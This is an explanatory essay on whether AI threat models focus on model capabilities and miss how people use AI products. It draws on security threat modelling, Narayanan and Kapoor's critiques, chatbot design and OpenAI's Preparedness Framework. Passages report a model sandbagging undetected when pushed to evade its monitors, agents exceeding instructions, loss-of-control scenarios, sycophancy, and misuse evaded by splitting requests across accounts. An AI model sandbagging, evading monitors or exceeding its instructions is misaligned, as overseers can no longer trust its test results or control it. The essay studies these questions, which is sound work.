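# Do AI threat models track model capabilities while missing how people actually use them?

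## What a threat model is, and the difference between what AI can do and how it is used

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and to whom. Researchers, companies and governments write threat models of artificial intelligence to decide which dangers to test for and which safeguards to pay for. Many of the best-known are capability-centred, meaning that they start from something the AI model (the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT) can do and describe the harm that this makes possible. For example, one might start from a model's ability to find flaws in software and describe how a criminal gang could use it to break into a hospital's computers. A use-centred threat model starts from people, products and incentives, such as lonely teenagers and a company that earns more the longer they stay in its app, and describes the harm that could result.

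Critics argue that the capability-centred approach overlooked harms that now seem ordinary. People grow dependent on companion chatbots (any they use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not the maker built them for that). Students hand in essays that a chatbot wrote. Spammers fill websites with slop, low-quality content generated in bulk with AI. None of these harms requires an unusually capable model. Defenders answer that the worst and least reversible dangers deserve attention first, even before they occur. Some researchers want to combine capability and use in one model of risk.

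### From computer security to AI safety

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, Adam Shostack (2008), then working on secure software at Microsoft, compared threat modeling to protecting a house from burglars. One can start with the jewellery, the burglar, or the doors and windows, which in software correspond to the assets, the attackers and the design. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, a guide for developers, starts with the assets and then looks for threats with the attacker's goals in mind. Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* lists early attempts to structure the work, including Ed Amoroso's attack trees of 1994 and STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up in 1999. Each of its six letters stands for something an attacker might do, such as impersonate someone, alter data or knock a service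 offline.

The classic security threat model consists of an attacker, an ability and a target. Even in security, people used the term loosely. Shostack remarked that "many things" were called threat models, and he doubted that starting from the attacker helped much when the attackers were a scattered crowd of anonymous hackers.

In AI safety the meaning is even looser. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice it published in 2025 for makers of general-purpose AI, uses "risk modelling" for what others call "threat modelling", because the latter has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. It defines this as specifying the pathways by which a risk from a model might become real. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so it also covers harm caused by a malfunctioning system or unintentionally by a business.

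### Capability, propensity, affordance and pattern of use

A capability is something a model can do when someone makes an effort to get it to. The European Commission asks developers to try to draw out a model's abilities with better prompts, extra tools and further training, and to match the effort that someone determined to misuse the model would make. A good capability test therefore estimates the upper limit of what a model can do, which most customers will never come near.

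A propensity is something a model tends to do, such as inventing facts. Sycophancy is another propensity, in which a model agrees with and flatters its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A model's propensities can differ from its capabilities. For example, a model that is able to identify the flaws in a bad business plan may still praise it.

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea of affordance, and the design theorist Donald Norman took it up. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) illustrates it with a chair, whose shape and stability, together with the human body and human custom, make sitting the natural thing to do. Writers on AI safety instead use the word for what the surroundings let an AI system do. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research define affordances as the resources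 and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has available. For example, a model with no outside connections can draft an email, but it needs access to a mailbox to send one. Stix and colleagues treat permissions separately, as what determines whether the system may send the email without asking anyone.

A pattern of use is what people do with an AI product, how often, and in what setting. Examining the model alone cannot reveal it. For example, two tutoring apps could be built on the same model, which is capable of writing a whole school essay. One app is instructed to answer with hints, while the other writes the essay on request and is free to use on a phone at midnight. A teacher would still expect different homework from the two groups of pupils despite the apps' identical capabilities, but finding out how different would require observing the pupils.

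### One harm, step by step

Suppose a pensioner loses her savings to a fraudulent email. An AI threat model of the loss might have five steps. First, an AI model can write fluent, friendly text in the pensioner's language. Second, a company sells access to the model so cheaply that ten thousand messages cost almost nothing. Third, a fraudster wants money and thinks of using the model to get it. Fourth, the pensioner reads the message, believes it and makes the transfer. Fifth, no safeguard, such as a mail filter or a bank's one-day hold on unusual payments, stops the message or the transfer.

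This loss would not happen if any one of the five were missing. If each message cost a hundred dollars, the scheme would be unprofitable. Without a fraudster, the same fluent text would be used for harmless things like birthday speeches. If the pensioner telephoned her son first, or the filter caught the email, she would keep her money. Different people control these steps (the developer, the product team, the police, the family and the bank), and each could prevent the loss without help from the others.

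Fraudsters wrote letters by hand long before they had language models. Removing the model blocks one way of committing the fraud, but the fraudster may go back to writing by hand. The model's contribution, called uplift, is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds a similar comparison into a procedure for assessing models that anyone can download, with an outline borrowed from security threat modelling. The assessor names the threat and the likely culprits, describes the risk and the defences that existed beforehand, looks for evidence of added ("marginal") risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions.

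The procedure gives opposite results for targeted email fraud and for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Email filters detect targeted fraud whether a person or a machine wrote it, so this existing defence still covers much of the new danger. For the images, Kapoor and colleagues found that adapted image models let non-experts produce pictures of a specific person, that many such models run on an ordinary phone or laptop, and that plausible defences were hard to find. They judged the added risk considerable. AI's abilities to produce text and images are comparable, and most of the difference between the two cases comes from the steps that follow.

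However, a threat model that treats capability as fixed goes out of date quickly, because capability can change within months while greed and credulity stay much the same. In early 2024 the same researchers rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. They explicitly assumed that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. By the time more than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an AI agent had found 77 per cent of the flaws in real software in one competition, and criminal groups were using general-purpose AI in their operations. The experts still could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

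### Three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) starts from the safety engineering principle that context determines whether a given capability causes harm. It proposes evaluating AI systems at three layers, each of which takes in more of that context.

At the capability layer, testers examine the model and its technical parts in isolation, using standard question sets, human raters or deliberate attempts to provoke bad output. The human interaction layer covers who uses the system, what they want from it, and what happens to them. Researchers study this layer through behavioural experiments, user research and monitoring of real use, which the team noted often differs from what designers intended. Some effects, such as growing isolation, may show up only after months. The systemic impact layer covers institutions,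 the economy and the natural environment, which researchers study through pilot releases, impact assessments and forecasts.

The team uses misinformation as its worked example. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on the reader, the setting and details such as whether the product labels synthetic content. Whether public knowledge suffers depends on sharing norms and on whether there are institutions that check facts. The scheme also fits dangers that people usually treat as purely matters of capability, such as hazardous biological information. At the first layer, testers can ask whether the model will output the information. At the second, they can ask how hard it is for a person to apply it, or how likely someone is to follow dangerous instructions by accident. At the third, they can model how a resulting biological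 agent might spread.

Weidinger and colleagues did not rank the layers or order them in time, and they described the boundaries between them as gradual. They placed cheating on school assignments at the systemic layer because what counts as cheating depends on the school. They also observed that a harm may be too small to detect in any single user and become noticeable only across a society. Other writers call this accumulative risk, which builds up from many small harms and has no single triggering event.

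The team then collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of by October 2023 and sorted the evaluations by layer. Most were at the capability layer, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. This is evidence of a lopsided field, but it counts only tests, and only as of three years ago. People may worry about a harm for years before anyone devises a test for it, and capability tests are the easiest to run before a product has any users.

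### Misuse, accident and structure

A second scheme sorts risks by cause. By the late 2010s, most writers on AI risk divided these risks into two kinds. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covers how criminals, states and others might use AI to cause harm intentionally, and leaves unintended harm to the field of AI safety. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) calls the two kinds misuse and accident. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and in an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road.

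They objected that both categories consider only the last step of the causal chain. They added structural risk, which arises from the way AI changes incentives and institutions and can't be traced to a single misuse or malfunction. They compared it to the European railways before the First World War. On one disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables helped cause the war by forcing governments to mobilise fast and all at once, although nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed.

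The same pressures can contribute to an event that looks like a plain accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive car would compare badly with rivals, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive. For such cases, Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed asking whether the level of risk would have stayed roughly the same if one person had behaved differently. If it would have, the structure needs attention.

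The threefold division survives under new names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides its chapter on emerging risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last being risks from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society. (European law uses "systemic risk" differently, for the large-scale harms that general-purpose models may pose.)

In a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the researcher Richard Ngo suggested dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment, in which an AI pursues bad ends of its own. Once AI systems act independently, a person will misuse one by telling it to go and do something, and from then on the two cases look much alike. Ngo would rather ask who the actors are. The ability to help design a biological weapon makes a different threat model if the user is a terrorist than if it is an army, which will have the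 AI whether or not a company releases it openly.

Everyday harms are hard to classify under this scheme. A pupil who submits a chatbot's essay has arguably misused it, but if take-home essays lose their value because every pupil has a chatbot, the problem looks structural. When a companion chatbot causes harm, it may be working exactly as designed, and the user may intend no harm to anyone. The case is then classed as structural by elimination, with no culprit to deter or fault to repair.

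### Two questions and three kinds of document

Reading threat models can show whether they neglect how people use AI. Whether they should pay more attention to it is a question of priorities, which depends on how bad the neglected harms are, whether those harms can be undone, and whether someone else is better placed to deal with them. For example, a developer could be right to leave students' use of AI for homework out of its threat models entirely if schools can handle it.

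The *International AI Safety Report 2026* openly chooses to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability, where it considers the science least developed, and aims to complement work on broader social impacts. It still reports that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. The first edition, in 2025, covered labour markets, privacy and the environment, yet it too drew a critical reply, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). A report can include social harms and still offer only methods meant for testing software.

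The answer to the factual question also depends on which documents one reads, and the debate tends to conflate three kinds. One kind is the safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Many safety frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks are deliberately narrow in scope. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the evaluation organisation wrote for an imaginary developer, covers only potential catastrophic risks.

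Academic lists of harms are far broader. DeepMind researchers published one for language models in 2021, and the 2023 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues covers six areas, including misinformation, malicious use and harm to human autonomy. Under autonomy, it gives the example of an AI system that becomes a person's trusted partner and then nudges them into unsafe behaviour. Lists like these are evidence that some researchers foresaw trouble with companion chatbots, but they don't show that developers acted on the warnings.

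Catastrophe scenarios are the third kind of threat model. Stix and colleagues gathered twelve in which humans lose control of AI and plotted them by severity and by how hard each would be to stop. Because capabilities and propensities remain poorly understood, they advise policymakers to focus on where an organisation installs a system, what it connects the system to, and what it allows the system to do unasked. Writers on catastrophe therefore do consider how AI is used, but they focus on decisions by armies, power companies and AI laboratories and hardly discuss the habits of ordinary customers.

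## The case that threat models look at the model and miss the harm

Several critics consider this neglect of ordinary customers a serious mistake. They include computer scientists, a philosopher and scholars of technology, and none of them sets out the whole argument in one place. Their combined argument runs roughly like this:

1. The same output from an AI model can be harmless or harmful, depending on who uses it and for what.
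2. The model usually lacks the information to tell the difference.
3. Harm comes only after someone has built a product on the model and people have started using it.
4. People use products in ways the designers did not intend, and nobody can deduce those uses from the technology alone.
5. The form of a product, and the way its maker earns money, influence what people do with it.

The five premises are enough to show that use matters too, so a threat model that covers only capability will miss some harms. A stronger claim is that a model's capabilities reveal little about the harm it will cause, so threat models should start somewhere else. That claim also requires that harm varies mostly with use and only slightly with capability, which the critics seldom argue for directly.

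### The phishing email

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of the argument about context in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks someone into opening a malicious file or typing a password into a fake website. A fraudster might ask a chatbot to write an email telling an accountant that a project deadline is urgent and that she should open the attachment. The result is a normal office email. The danger is in the attachment, which the chatbot has no access to, so it couldn't refuse to write every phishing email without also refusing to write ordinary ones.

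In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models wrote persuasive phishing emails to a particular person from publicly available information. But they argue that training can't teach a model to recognise a fact it hasn't been given.

The same problem arises with homework and propaganda. A chatbot can't determine whether a question about the causes of the First World War comes from a pupil's assignment. On propaganda, Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore ask a completely truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself.

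The essay allows a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to make them without any information about the user. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults as another exception, but changed the text after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect consent either. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, whereas a developer could hardly justify blocking all emails.

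This correction weakens the claim in the essay's title, because a safeguard inside the model can work without information about context as long as few people have an innocent reason to make the request. It is an empirical question how many dangerous requests meet that condition. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped a bioterrorist. A developer could still block a narrower set of requests, such as ways to make a known virus more contagious, and accept complaints from virologists. A reply to the essay, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues for deciding case by case whether to intervene in the model, in the product around it or in the wider setting.

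The phishing example also depends on the model handling only one part of the crime. An AI agent that researches the victim, builds the fake website, sends the email and collects the passwords has access to nearly all the evidence, so its developer can reasonably train it to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to review an account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of requests and so reveal far more than any single one. A careful criminal can undermine both methods by splitting the job among several accounts or by running an openly available model on their own computer.

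The argument so far concerns misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor apply it less firmly to accidents and bias. They don't apply it to people who rely too much on faulty medical or legal advice, a problem for which they say it makes sense to study the model. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night isn't misusing it either, so the critics need a different argument for that case.

### From invention to adoption

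Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly. They separate invention (new methods that make AI more capable), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption. In an example from the law review site Jotwell, the next version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and adoption happens when law firms take up the tool. Each step has its own speed limits, and they expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

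A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), locates both benefits and risks at deployment, when people put AI to use. A better model affects society only through a long chain of causes, and companies, users and governments can intervene all along it. On this view, the speed at which capabilities improve is less worrying.

People's use of AI can lag far behind what the models can do. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users were using one on any given day. Use rose sharply once OpenAI made the product switch between models automatically. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. These figures describe typical users in 2024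 and 2025, but harm can come from atypical users.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes the slow timetable and objects to setting aside a class of risks as speculative. The project also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. If its forecasters are right about speed, companies and governments will have less time to intervene between a new capability and its effects. Most harms would still depend on what people did with the capability.

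In the follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss predictions for 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published in 2021. They found his account of the technology eerily accurate and his account of its social effects mostly wrong, which he conceded. They add that most observers were surprised by companion chatbots and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot's flattery seems to feed a user's delusions, while the election manipulation that many people expected had not happened. They had warned about chatbots and mental health, by analogy with social media, but they grant that giving such a warning is much easier than predicting which problems will appear.

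This is good evidence that one can't infer social effects from a list of capabilities. It is also a problem for anyone who hopes to replace capability-centred threat models with use-centred ones. If social effects surprise nearly everybody, a threat model that starts from lonely teenagers may be as wrong as one that starts from a model's test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and want institutions to rely less on prediction of any kind and more on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

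### Designers and the people around a technology

Scholars of science and technology argued long before ChatGPT that designers don't control what a technology becomes. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) brought that argument to researchers working on fair machine learning. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore its surroundings. The paper describes five "traps" that follow from this habit.

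Researchers fall into the framing trap when they model too little of the system. Courts in the United States use software to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing. Its developer might guarantee that, with certain cut-off scores, racial disparity will stay below some percentage. But a judge decides whether the defendant goes home, and if she follows the scores only some of the time, the guarantee may fail even if the software doesn't change. Researchers fall into the ripple effect trap when they forget that people react to a tool. A judge who sees a score before deciding may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it because she resents a private company's influence on her court.

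The portability trap is to assume that a tool will work the same way elsewhere. Selbst and colleagues take their example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or how they would meter and pay for the electricity. A test in France would have shown correctly that the generators could produce power, and it would have revealed nothing about why they failed. (The remaining traps are to suppose that mathematics can capture everything people mean by fairness, and to overlook solutions that involve no technology.)

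The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar case about AI safety in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate for future dangers as well as current ones, and wanted researchers to study AI as part of larger social systems.

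Some people think this stretches the term "AI safety" too far. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who found it absurd to confuse the survival of civilisation with who appears in AI-generated pictures. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) disagrees, holding that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. That standard need not favour work on everyday harms, because the severity of a harm is one reason to work on it.

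The argument about fairness doesn't automatically extend to safety, however. Selbst and colleagues consider it an error to look for fairness inside software because fairness has no meaning apart from a society and its rules. Cheating and consent also depend on social rules. A virus, by contrast, infects people whatever their customs, and those customs don't determine whether a recipe for making one works. The argument from technology studies is therefore strongest for harms that social rules define. It is weaker for physical harms, although it still matters who has the recipe and who might stop them.

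### The chatbot as a choice of product

In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) focus on the product rather than its users. They argue that companies chose to build general-purpose chatbots, and that this form causes harm of its own. AI doesn't need a chat interface; AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures without one. Ghosh and colleagues separate harms that come from the model, the interface and deployment, and most of their new arguments concern the interface.

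A search engine lists sources for the reader to compare, and a spreadsheet shows the formulas behind a result. A chatbot usually gives one fluent answer without showing the intermediate steps. Ghosh and colleagues argue that users gradually lose the habit of doing those steps themselves. The conversation also has no natural boundaries, so someone who came for homework help can start talking about despair in the same window, and the chatbot will tend to go along with whatever comes next.

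The oldest evidence Ghosh and colleagues cite is the best support for the strong claim. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a therapist chatbot that only matched patterns in what people typed. He reported that very short exposure could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". A capability test would have found almost nothing in ELIZA to worry about. Yet Ghosh and colleagues also note that the limits of earlier chatbots soon became obvious, whereas current ones can keep up a long and coherent conversation. This gain in capability presumably makes a months-long attachment much easier to sustain, so even this kind of harm depends partly on what the model can do.

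Ghosh and colleagues suggest sliders, editors and structured searches as alternatives, or chatbots that give several answers to a question of opinion. They mention Google's NotebookLM, which organises its answers around the user's uploaded documents and cites them. They acknowledge that conversation helps some disabled people and language learners, and that the long-term effects of chatbots have yet to be studied. Their case draws on other people's studies. A direct test would give similar groups the same model through different interfaces and follow them for months. Their list of harms also includes the electricity and water that data centres use, which any AI product would need if enough people used it.

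### An ability that only a few people need

Suppose a model could guide a biology student with no laboratory experience through making and releasing a virus that spreads like influenza and kills far more people. Out of a billion users, perhaps ten would want to do it. A survey of how people use the product would probably not find them, and everyone else's habits would be irrelevant. The most important fact about that model would be its capability, so the strong claim is false as a general rule.

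Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a response to the journalist Derek Thompson. AI may change the labour market slowly because firms have to reorganise around it, but attackers don't have to wait for that. They say their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society prepares.

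They reply that the defences should sit between the model's output and the victim. Even with instructions, the student would still have to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and acquire skills that people normally learn through hands-on practice. They had objected in 2024 to an OpenAI study that compared people looking for information about biological threats with and without a language model, because a few hours of searching is a small part of making a weapon. Governments could improve the screening of synthetic biology orders, track access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to attempt an attack with AI to find the gaps. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

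Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with keeping dangerous models out of circulation, which they expect to gain a few months at most because publicly available models are so close behind the best ones. They point to automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download those tools, and they became a core part of defence. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, likewise argues in his newsletter Educated Guesswork (2026) that guardrails can't stop sophisticated users, who can switch to open models, and that it is necessary to deal with the consequences of misuse downstream.

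This is a serious answer to the question of where to put defences. But it doesn't justify the strong claim, because a government deciding whether to pay for screening this year needs to know what models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor want that information too. Their 2024 essay recommends red teaming, in which testers try to misuse a system, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead the work, because a developer that discovered an ability it couldn't remove would have to admit it was releasing the model anyway. In the 2025 guide, they say they plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into a system that warns when AI reaches capability thresholds. They regard reaching these thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for large effects.

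Downstream defence also takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it requires many public bodies to cooperate, that the American federal government is bad at this, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. They also accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. A delay of a few months would do little against spam, but it could help a great deal against a pandemic if the screening system were half built. A model that can coach a beginner through laboratory work also removes part of the obstacle that the downstream argument relies on.

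The strong claim is more convincing for harms that need only abilities most chatbots already have, such as writing a passable school essay or sounding sympathetic. A slightly higher score on a capability test does little to predict how many pupils will hand in a chatbot's essay. The model is still worth examining in these cases, but for propensities such as sycophancy rather than capabilities. Testers could look for these propensities before release if they held conversations as long as those that lonely users have.

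## The case for starting from capabilities

In their safety frameworks, AI developers plan for people like the biology student with the virus. These frameworks start from what a model can do. One example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains why the company tracks some dangers and leaves others out. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025, and said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two models the company released that November, still uses version 2's three categories of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research.

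### From threat model to safeguard

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a high bar. Britain's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). (The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.)

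In biology, the threat model describes terrorists without state backing who make a known biological weapon with a model's help. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help beyond what 2021 tools could offer. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish once connected to laboratory equipment.

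The tests estimate what determined terrorists could get out of the model. Testers therefore use a version that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best supporting software. The tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release, and include questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If a model reaches that score, the company can order slower and more expensive checks, such as studies in a working laboratory. A group of senior staff reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

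OpenAI must not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It might train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch accounts for suspicious requests, or give access only to people it trusts. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and version 2 commits the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

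This threat model does include use. The High threshold specifies a user (a novice), a task, and the tools the user would have without the model. But OpenAI has to imagine this user, because such people would rarely appear in a survey of its customers.

### Five criteria and two dangers

OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if it meets five criteria. The table applies these criteria to two dangers, AI help with making a biological weapon and gradual dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI doesn't rate chatbot dependence, so the last column is an interpretation of OpenAI's definitions. "Frontier AI" means the most capable models of the day.

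| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Slow dependence on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes. A beginner gets expert help at each stage. | Arguable. The path to harming one user is clear, but the path to thousands of grave injuries needs more assumptions. |
| **Measurable:** tests of the ability closely track the potential for severe harm | Mostly. Tests can cover the knowledge a beginner lacks, though not the beginner's skill with laboratory equipment. | No. Harmless and harmful chatbots can both sound sympathetic. |
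| **Severe:** the harm could reach OpenAI's bar | Yes. | Only if one adds up many separate cases. |
| **Net new:** nobody could cause it at that scale, with those people or at that cost using older tools | Yes, for beginners. Governments have long been able to make such weapons. | Arguable. People confided in ELIZA in the 1960s, but ELIZA couldn't keep up a months-long relationship with millions of them. |
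| **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Yes. Nobody can recall a virus. | No. The company, the user or the family can step in. |

The chatbot case most clearly fails the fifth criterion, because dependence develops over months and the company can change the product during that time. An epidemic also takes time to spread, but it meets the criterion if nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

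Severity is less clear. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and that dependence on it gravely harms one in 50,000. Those 10,000 people would be enough to meet OpenAI's definition, which doesn't require the injuries to happen in one event. The company's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, has a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but these must come from a single incident.

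Since a danger must meet all five criteria, version 2 excludes chatbot dependence by design. OpenAI states that its other safety work covers many harms that do not meet the criteria, and that it studies effects on emotional well-being outside the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists mental health tests with simulated users in its health chapter, separate from its preparedness chapter. The framework's omissions are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI ignores everyday harms. However, the framework prevents OpenAI from releasing a High model without adequate safeguards, but has no equivalent rule for a model that does badly on a mental health test.

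### Warning before the first disaster

The main argument for starting from capabilities is that developers cannot use usage data to anticipate a harm that has never happened. OpenAI says in a footnote about its threat models that experience with released models is an important source of information about existing risks, but that a new kind of severe harm may require significant safeguards before it has occurred.

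A clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If AI-assisted epidemics had a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 94 per cent chance of three years without one. The record would also come from older models, which might have been unable to help anyone cause an epidemic. Usage data is much better at revealing frequent harms. If one user in 50,000 were harmed each year, a large company would have thousands of cases to learn from, provided it looked for them.

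A capability test can give earlier warning, because a model must be able to help with an attack before anyone can use it for one. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology. In June, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company described how it was strengthening its safeguards because its models were approaching the High threshold. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards.

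Three months may be enough for a company to prepare refusals and monitoring for its own product, but it is probably far too short for governments to organise screening of DNA orders, the sort of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. There was more time in cybersecurity. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, released its first model rated High in February 2026 and rated a model Critical that September.

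The Frontier Model Forum describes the thresholds as "if-then" rules, which a developer can use to avoid adopting heavy safeguards years too early. The rules also make it harder for the developer to invent excuses after a worrying test result, because it has already written down what it will do.

Early warning is more valuable when harm can't be undone. If a tutoring app gives away too many answers, its maker can change it next week, and the pupils can catch up. The first cases help protect everyone else. With a contagious virus, the first case may start the whole catastrophe. Some decisions about AI are irreversible too. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't get them back from everyone who has downloaded them.

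However, this reasoning supports caution about all irreversible harms, including slow ones. A pupil who leaves school unable to write an argument may never learn to, and a suicide is as final as a death from a virus. Defenders can reply that slow harms leave time to protect most of the potential victims. I think they are right in principle, but the time only helps if somebody is counting the early victims, so their reply is also a reason to collect usage data.

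### Testing one ability instead of listing every use

AI is a general-purpose technology, which the Frontier Model Forum considers one of the main difficulties in assessing its risks. A nuclear power station has one clearly defined purpose, and engineers can list the ways it might fail. But people may ask the same AI model to plan a wedding, repair a database and explain a blood test, and no developer could list all such uses in advance. A developer can instead test an ability that many uses share. For example, criminals, armies, bank security teams and AI agents that exceed their instructions could all use an ability to find software flaws, and a developer that knows how strong this ability is can plan for all of them.

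Starting from capabilities still requires thinking about use. There are also too many abilities to test them all, so someone has to imagine a harmful use before deciding that an ability is worth testing. The forum's report says that analysts can start with a catastrophe and ask how AI might contribute, or start with an ability and ask how it might lead to harm, and that effective threat modelling usually combines the two. It also suggests investigating how people use released models to discover risks that nobody had thought of.

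Another advantage of capabilities is that developers can test them before release, when they can still fix or withhold the model. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it has a propensity to use them to cause harm. Developers would then consider the results when deciding about training and release.

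SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how this can work. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, got access to the model about three weeks before its public release. It tested several versions, including one with OpenAI's separate filters around the model switched off. An early version without these filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along, so customers might never have noticed the problem, but the early model would rarely have refused a criminal who got past the filters.

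A reassuring test result deserves less trust than an alarming one. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to bring them out. A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection in tests where the company pushed the model to evade its monitors. These tests showed that the model could sandbag when instructed, and OpenAI found it better aligned overall than its predecessor. But if models keep getting better at sandbagging, a low score will become weaker evidence that a model is safe.

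### Easy tests and cheaper harms

One objection to the five criteria is that measurability steers attention towards whatever is easy to test. Secrecy, for example, makes the danger from nuclear weapons harder to test for without making it less deadly. Version 2 of the framework moved nuclear and radiological dangers out of the tracked group, and OpenAI explained this partly by saying that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It also pointed to physical obstacles, such as getting hold of fissile material.

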